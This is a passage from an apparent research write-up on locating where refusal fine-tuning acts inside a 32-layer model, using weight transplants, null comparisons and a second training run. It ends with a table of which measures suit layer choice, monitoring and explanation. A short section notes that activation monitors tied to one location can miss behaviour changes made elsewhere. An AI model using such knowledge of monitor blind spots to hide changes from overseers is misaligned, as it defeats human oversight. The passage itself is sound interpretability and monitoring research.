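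If tuning had spread its effect evenly across the 32 layers and the layers did not interact, any five would account for 16% of the effect. The 19 blocks of five consecutive layers that don't overlap with layers 12 to 16 recover at most 18% of the effect when inserted and remove at most 25%. Layers 12 to 16 from a model tuned on code move the score by less than 0.3, as do randomly rotated weight changes. Patching each model with its own activations changes nothing.

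A second training run on the same data puts the strongest block at layers 14 to 18. The exact boundaries therefore belong to one checkpoint, and the evidence for a general claim about this training method is limited to a somewhat wider region. The final wording might be:

On harmful requests in the chat template, inserting the tuned weights of layers 12 to 16 into the base model produces 30% of the increase in refusal score, and removing them from the tuned model removes 50% of it. No five-layer block outside this range has as large an effect, but the full behaviour also needs changes elsewhere in the model. In a second training run, the block with the largest effect was layers 14 to 18.

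This claim is only about where changed weights affect refusal. These layers may not compute the decision to refuse, and they may not be the best ones to edit. If several separate blocks had matched the 30% and 50%, the researcher would have had to drop the claim that these layers are special, however steep the first curve looked.

### Measures for different purposes

Choosing a layer to monitor takes less evidence, because the layer only has to reveal the behaviour reliably. The best layer to monitor may not be the best one to change. *Human Interventions as Labels* found that, in five model families, a classifier could detect a behaviour from activations in much earlier layers than those where changing the activations affected it. *COMPASS* (2026) found that steering the attention heads whose activations best distinguished correct from incorrect mathematical answers brought little or no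 improvement, and sometimes did harm.

Wang and Veitch point out that changes in completely unrelated places can alter the behaviour, so a monitor tied to one location may detect nothing unusual while the model's answers change.

| Purpose | Suitable measures | Not enough on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing layers to tune | Training trials on several blocks, with equal numbers of trainable weights and several seeds | Weight change, or patching results from a model that someone has already tuned |
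| Monitoring | Classifiers on activations at several depths; debiased similarity and average shift on relevant prompts; regular tests of the answers | Transplants, which show where a change matters but not whether activations there reveal it |
| Explaining what tuning changed | Weight transplants in both directions, with the interaction and null comparisons; activation patching to trace how the effect reaches the output | Profiles of weight change or activation similarity |
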